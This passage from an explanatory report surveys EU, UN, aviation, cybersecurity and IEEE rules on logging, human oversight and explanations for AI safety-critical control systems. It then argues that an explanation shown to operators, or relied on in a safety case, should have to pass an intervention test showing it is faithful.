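The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A controller can fall into this category in two main ways. It may be a safety component in one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical digital infrastructure, road traffic management, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It may also be a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that the EU laws listed in Annex I already require an outside body to assess.

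In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that software used solely for performance optimisation or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that only reduces a cooling plant's energy use is therefore probably outside the high-risk rules, but one whose failure could overheat a hospital might not get this exemption.

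| System | Source of its main AI rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety software in an electricity grid | AI Act, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety controller in a lift | AI Act, Annex I (Section A) | 2 August 2028 |
| Industrial robot | Machinery law, with AI requirements still to be added | By 2 August 2028 |
| Car | Vehicle law, including UN regulations | End of January 2027 at the earliest for the new UN regulation |
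| Aircraft or air traffic control | Aviation law | Rules still in draft |

The EU AI Act exempts cars and aircraft, listed in Section B of Annex I, from most of its requirements. Both industries already had approval authorities and safety rules, and a second set of rules could have conflicted with those. EU lawmakers expect the industries' own rules to include matching requirements "in due course". The 2026 amendments moved machinery into Section B and gave the European Commission a deadline for adding the requirements for machinery, but not for cars or aircraft.

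### Logs, instructions and a stop button

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for control systems the Act does not list what each entry must contain. A log could meet these aims and still record no reason for any action, like the log the Lion Air mechanics had.

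Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system's instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and the means of human oversight. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The overseer must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people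 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The overseer can use these powers on one action or the whole system, but the Act gives the overseer no right to change a rule. An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider, the company that first put it on the market. The 2026 amendments specify what the original provider must then supply, including known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. These requirements are the part of the Act most useful to someone planning to edit a policy.

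Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from these rules until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage repairs, because after a significant change the owner would have to bring the whole system up to the Act's standard. Raising one threshold would probably not count as a significant change, but retraining the controller might.

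### Who has a right to an explanation?

Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that are based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

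Article 86 does not cover critical infrastructure, so a household that loses power because of a grid's safety software cannot use it the way a rejected job applicant can. The Act also exempts these infrastructure systems from its fundamental-rights impact assessment and keeps their registration out of the public EU database. Lawmakers were probably worried about helping attackers, though a short account of why a street lost power need not reveal much. Article 86 does not cover cars or aircraft either, so it applies to almost none of the critical control actions discussed so far.

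Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the 2026 amendments did not postpone it. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

### Cars must come with a safety case

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries concerned six months to object. The regulation will take effect then unless more than a fifth of them do. A parallel global regulation covers countries, such as the United States, that do not use the UN's approval system.

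According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the two regulations rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car stops for pedestrians who step out at night, argue that its sensors can detect them in time, and support this with track tests and simulations.

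A self-driving car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). This standard leaves room for interpretation, and in May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply it, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The explanation would go to the approval authority and cover the car as a whole, so it would not tell a passenger why the car braked on a particular occasion.

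Cars must also record safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must report serious occurrences. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes these requirements for the global version of the regulation. Investigators can use such data to reconstruct a crash and rerun it in a simulator, but they still have to work out the cause from the record of what the car sensed and did.

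Intervention is more complicated in a car than in a plant, because switching the system off leaves a moving vehicle without a driver unless somebody takes over. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed changes to both regulations, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. For one class of system, the car would start handing over control only if it determined that the user was available to drive. If it then broke off the handover, it would have to tell the user promptly and give the reason. This would be a direct duty to explain a control action to the person affected, but it would cover only broken-off handovers.

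### What aviation regulators want explained

The most detailed requirements for explanations come from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as giving people "understandable, reliable and relevant" information about how an application produces its results. The paper separates what engineers, certifiers and investigators need from what a pilot or air traffic controller needs during operations.

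EASA wants developers to decide which outputs to explain to pilots and controllers, present each explanation clearly, and match its detail and timing to the situation. The user should be able to ask for more. The explanation should also help the user judge whether the action is appropriate, which is the purpose Westin and colleagues argued for after the MAHALO experiment. Developers should ensure that the explanation is valid and indicate how reliable the output is.

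These objectives are guidance, and the binding rules are not finished. EASA's first formal proposal, in November 2025, set out general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the specifications to each part of aviation.

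In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a new draft of the concept paper for comment. The draft extends the paper to cover reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the user may supervise from far away or be absent. When nobody is present to read a display, the explanations that engineers and investigators use matter more.

### Guidance for industrial plants

Chemical plants, waterworks and power stations run on operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is voluntary and treats AI mainly as a security and safety risk.

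It lists a lack of explainability among those risks, because staff who cannot tell why a model produced an output will struggle to diagnose its errors. It also warns that staff may lose manual skills. The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety, and they want fail-safes that let a plant keep running when the AI fails. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions. Under that advice, the agent that asked to close a cooling valve could make the request, but a person or a system other than a language model would have to judge whether closing it was safe.

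### A scale for transparency

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 (none) to 5. It has separate scales for different audiences, including users, the public, certifiers and accident investigators. The scale for users runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Written information about how the system behaves |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
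| 3 | On request, an explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

A buyer can use the scale to write a specific requirement, such as level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators. A higher level means more explanation, but not necessarily better explanation. Experienced air traffic controllers in Hurter and colleagues' study preferred a plain solution over a fuller display, so level 5 might be the wrong target for live work.

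### Does any of them require a faithful explanation?

The texts differ in how close they come to ruling out explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

| Text | What it requires or recommends | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Output that people can "interpret" | No specific test |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "Clear and meaningful" explanations | No specific test |
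| UN Regulation No. 185 | A safety case for the car | Only if the safety case relies on the explanation |
| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Clear, timely and valid explanations | Validity, without a prescribed causal test |
| CISA's joint guidance | Outputs that staff can understand and question | No specific test |
| IEEE 7001 | Information that is "honest" and relevant to causes | In the definition, without a causal test |

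IEEE 7001 has the best definition because it covers both honesty and causes. But assessors award a level by checking that the required feature is present. A driving VLA that displays a sentence before every manoeuvre might therefore seem eligible for one of the top levels even if, as with ORION, the sentence's meaning did not affect the path. EASA's "validity" could fill this gap if regulators interpreted it as requiring the stated cause to pass an intervention test.

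EU data-protection law has come closer than the AI Act. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". It suggested that telling them how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Anyone with access to the scoring program could check this kind of counterfactual explanation. The ruling concerns automated decisions about people's data, so it would rarely apply to a braking car.

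### Should the law require more?

The case for a stricter rule is that stated reasons that don't reflect the real cause of an action mislead both operators and engineers, and that a basic intervention test requires relatively few simulations. Suppose a manufacturer takes 200 simulated scenes in which the car brakes and displays "braking for pedestrian", then reruns each without the pedestrian. If the car still brakes in 60 of them, the pedestrian wasn't necessary for braking in 30% of the scenes. Engineers would have to examine those 60, because some may contain a second good reason to brake. The test still needs only 200 reruns, far fewer than the 300,000 failure-free runs it can take to show that a failure is rare.

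Many engineers would reply that safe behaviour matters more than explained behaviour. A pedestrian is better off with a car that always stops, even for obscure reasons, than with one that fails to stop and accurately explains why. A paper that EASA submitted to the UN's aviation body in 2026 similarly suggests that AI tools may not need formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies their outputs. Researchers also still disagree about how to measure faithfulness, so a legal test written now could give manufacturers a reason to optimise for a poor measure. The EU has already postponed its rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late.

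The reply is convincing where a separate program can check every output before it takes effect, as a power-flow solver can for many changes to a grid, but it is weaker for cars. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so showing that a car does no worse would take about 300 million miles without a death. No new model has that record when it goes on sale, and after an edit to its controller, it is unclear how much of the old record still applies. Manufacturers therefore have to use test results to predict how the car will behave in situations they didn't test, which requires knowing what the car responds to. If it stops because it detects pedestrians, success on one street is good evidence that it will stop on the next, but a car that responds to their shadows may pass tests in daylight and fail to stop at night.

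A reasonable rule would therefore let manufacturers sell a car that gives no reasons for its actions, provided they can prove it safe by other means. But it would require a manufacturer that shows a reason to an operator, or relies on one in a safety case, to supply evidence that the reason is faithful. For cars, this may not need a new law, because a safety case already has to support its claims with evidence, and an approval authority could ask for intervention test results.
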